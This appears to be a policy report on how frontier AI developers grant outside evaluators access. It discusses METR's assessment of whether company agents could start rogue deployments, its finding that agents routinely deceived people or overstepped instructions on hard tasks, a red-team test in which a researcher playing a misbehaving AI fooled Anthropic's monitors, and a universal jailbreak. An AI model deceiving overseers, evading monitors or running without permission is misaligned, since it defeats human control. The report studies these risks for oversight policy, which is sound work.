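- **Records of the tests.** Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said that they did not log or keep the evaluators' prompts and the model's replies. Anthropic uses a similar setting, and OpenAI offered one on request where technically feasible.
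- **Publication.** Z.ai said evaluators could publish without its approval after release. Anthropic and xAI reviewed reports first and could redact them. OpenAI required approval for anything based on pre-release access. At Google DeepMind, company staff rated the severity of what the evaluators found and wrote the reports.

Z.ai would rank first on these answers alone. Its answers may well be accurate, but generous terms are weak evidence of commitment until someone uses them to publish something the company would rather keep private.

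Published weights make developers harder to compare. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai released the weights of the models in the survey, so anyone can fine-tune those models or study their activations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its early 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having "no company involvement", whereas METR tested GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 in partnership with their developers. By publishing weights, DeepSeek has in one respect given outsiders more access than most evaluators of closed models get. But outsiders get this access only after release, when a warning comes too late to stop anything, and they learn nothing from it about how the company behaves. A developer may also publish weights mainly to win users.

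A list of the access evaluators received doesn't show whether they could finish their work. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration. As Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out, the public then had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

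### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Most outside evaluations have examined one model, shortly before its release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess whole companies instead, examining each one periodically and combining the results into public reports on the industry.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first exercise, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May.

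METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence about the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

| Question | What METR tested or observed itself | What the companies supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harm could agents do? | Six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure | How staff used agents in their work |
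| Motive: would agents try? | Cheating in METR's own tests | Private reports of incidents, and information about training and internal red-teaming |
| Opportunity: would safeguards stop them? | How well models did without written reasoning, and how misleading their reasoning could be | The models' architecture, the monitoring set-ups, and statements about how they trained the reasoning |

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not keep it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. They could already complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth and strategy. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had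 done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

The companies gave METR enough information about the models' architecture to conclude that none of the models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator who could only read the transcripts would have had to assume this. Because the models had to write out such reasoning, a monitor reading the text would be likely to catch a complicated plot. METR says the depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

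The terms were better than those of METR's earlier work, but still favoured the companies:

- The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a notice, and made minor edits after their comments.
- Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details disappeared without notice.

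METR also held back voluntarily. It says its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These admissions make the report more credible, because few readers could have discovered this on their own.

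The clearest difference between the four companies was METR's three-week test inside Anthropic, a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started. A researcher playing a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, the closest human equivalent of a chain of thought. METR reported that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but didn't rank them. Readers therefore know more about Anthropic's weaknesses than about the other companies', but Anthropic didn't necessarily have the most.

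### What it means that four firms granted the same level

All four companies took part, so their participation can't show which of them is more committed. Their practices had differed a few months earlier, when OpenAI reported sharing a helpful-only model, Google DeepMind shared a model with its filters off, and Meta's practice was unknown.

All four may be committed, or the terms may have made joining safe for any firm. The right to leave silently is the main reason to suspect the latter. In the earlier invented example, an uncommitted firm gains 10 from being believed and loses 12 if a damaging finding comes out. Suppose it spends 1 on taking part, and the evaluators have an 80 per cent chance of finding something serious. If it can't leave, its average result is 10 − 1 − 0.8 × 12 = −0.6, so it stays away. If it can leave silently, it does so when the evaluators find something, losing only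 the 1 it spent, and it keeps the full gain when they don't. The average becomes 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so the firm joins.

Staying until publication would still be evidence of commitment in this example. If half the firms that join are committed, and the evaluators find nothing serious at those firms, then committed firms make up 83 per cent of those named in the final report. But this assumes that an uncommitted firm must leave to prevent a finding from being published. In METR's pilot, it could also have asked for a redaction, which would have drawn attention only if METR judged the missing passage highly relevant.

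Outsiders also can't tell whether any company withdrew from the exercise. METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon is not in the report. METR may have worked with Amazon on something else, so the absence is not evidence that Amazon withdrew. METR could remove this uncertainty in the next exercise by naming every company that begins it.

The absence of xAI and the Chinese developers is equally hard to interpret. METR's summary doesn't list the companies it invited, so these developers may have declined or may never have been invited.

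The four companies' public records diverged again in the autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements for outside evaluators to work in their offices. Google and Meta have announced nothing comparable, though they may have private arrangements. This difference is more informative than the pilot, because on-site evaluators can examine how a company behaves and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was legally required to admit them. The difference may be temporary, since METR tentatively planned to repeat its joint exercise in late 2026 and Google or Meta could still sign similar agreements.

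### What is required, and from when

Since only access beyond what the law requires can set a developer apart, observers need to know which rules already apply.

| Rule or pledge | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | A voluntary way to comply with binding rules that have applied since August 2025 | "Adequate", with examples that include activations and gradients |
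| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Not yet in effect; audits start in 2028 | What the auditor reasonably needs |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No published minimum |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers of closed models that agree to take part | Voluntary; officials finished the framework in August 2026 | The government may have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |

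The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models, including safety evaluations for the most capable. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, according to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and the Act as adopted let the European Commission start fining developers a year later. The EU's Code of Practice is one way to comply, and CSET stresses that it is voluntary. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess each model, unless it is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. Few evaluators are available, so signatories will sometimes be unable to find one.

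According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code's examples of adequate access include activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, as well as the model versions with the fewest safeguards. A signatory that provides all of these is doing roughly what the Code describes. None of the eight entries in the institute's survey mentions activations or gradients, so in late 2025 a developer could still stand out by doing what the Code suggests. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so a commitment under the Code can't explain its participation in METR's pilot.

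Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 at the earliest (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). No developer has therefore had an audit because of the law, and any that hires an auditor before 2028 is doing so before the law requires an audit. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

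The audit covers the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls. That is closer to employee-like access than to testing a model, and an auditor might complete it without prompting a model at all. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted report and send it to the state. The developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or at most 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. A firm with a great deal to hide might prefer the fine, but refusing a compulsory audit would be conspicuous and would be much stronger evidence against the firm than refusing a voluntary one is now.

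The law will also require developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. That should fill in several of the "not disclosed" entries in the first table.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether their internal controls were working. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), which means that nobody can enforce it in court.

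The Accord had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The deadlines also don't specify what an auditor may see. If all six companies announce an auditor by New Year, the announcements won't distinguish the companies from one another, though their contracts with the auditors might.

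By May 2026 the US government had testing agreements with five developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updates to the ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. In June, Executive Order 14409 added a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

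Outsiders can't use these tests to compare companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had not released the framework it finished in August. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review covers only closed models, so a developer that publishes its weights might be missing from the programme because the government never asked it to join.

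### When a government asks a developer to wait

A developer may also withhold access because a government wants it to. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites an official who told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and made the request "because they're American companies".

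Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that the model was available only to some US organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The article also reported the White House's request, but someone who read only the headline might have concluded that Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny.

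That conclusion would have been hard to defend. If committed and uncommitted firms would both do as the White House asked, complying is not evidence of commitment or the lack of it. METR staff were also at Anthropic in September, before the wider access announced in October, working on an assessment begun in August of how AI affects the company's research. A company trying to keep evaluators away would be unlikely to allow that. Still, a firm that wanted to avoid the institute would have found the request convenient, and outsiders could not have known that was its motive.

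By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed its decision, the Telegraph reported. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says that American developers can now give the institute early access without going against the administration. They still don't have to, but a developer that withholds a new model can no longer give the September request as its reason, so a refusal would now be stronger evidence of weak commitment.

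### Did deeper access go with kept promises?

If deep access is a sign of commitment, the firms that grant it should keep their other promises more often. No published study appears to have tested this. A researcher would need to list each firm's promises, judge which ones it had kept, and estimate what it gave up to keep them.

There are very few firms to compare. Only two of the eight in the first table, Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to let evaluators work inside the company for months. If only those two had good records on their promises, there would be a 1 in 28 chance (3.6 per cent) of such a match arising by coincidence. If a third firm also had a good record, the chance would rise to 3 in 28, or almost 11 per cent, and the result would miss the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. Even a perfect match might have another explanation, since the two firms differ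 from Alibaba or Z.ai in many ways besides access.

Counting broken promises would also penalise the firms that let outsiders look for them. The public learned from METR's review that Anthropic may have crossed one of its own warning thresholds, so a naive count could easily associate deeper access with worse behaviour.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI avoids some of these problems, because their chief executives made similar pledges of employee-like access on the same day, 12 September 2026. Anthropic announced 33 days later that METR's access had begun, on terms close to the pledge. OpenAI took 65 days to sign its agreements, which offer less access. Anthropic had already hosted a METR researcher in March, so the firm with the longer record of deep access followed through sooner and more fully. But OpenAI had also let investigators in that summer, and the comparison covers only one promise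 and two firms.

The Accord will soon provide a slightly larger test, because six companies with very different records on access have made the same promises with the same deadlines. By February, the public should be able to see which of them have at least hired an auditor. But hiring one costs companies of this size very little, so even a firm that would break an expensive promise has little reason to break this one.
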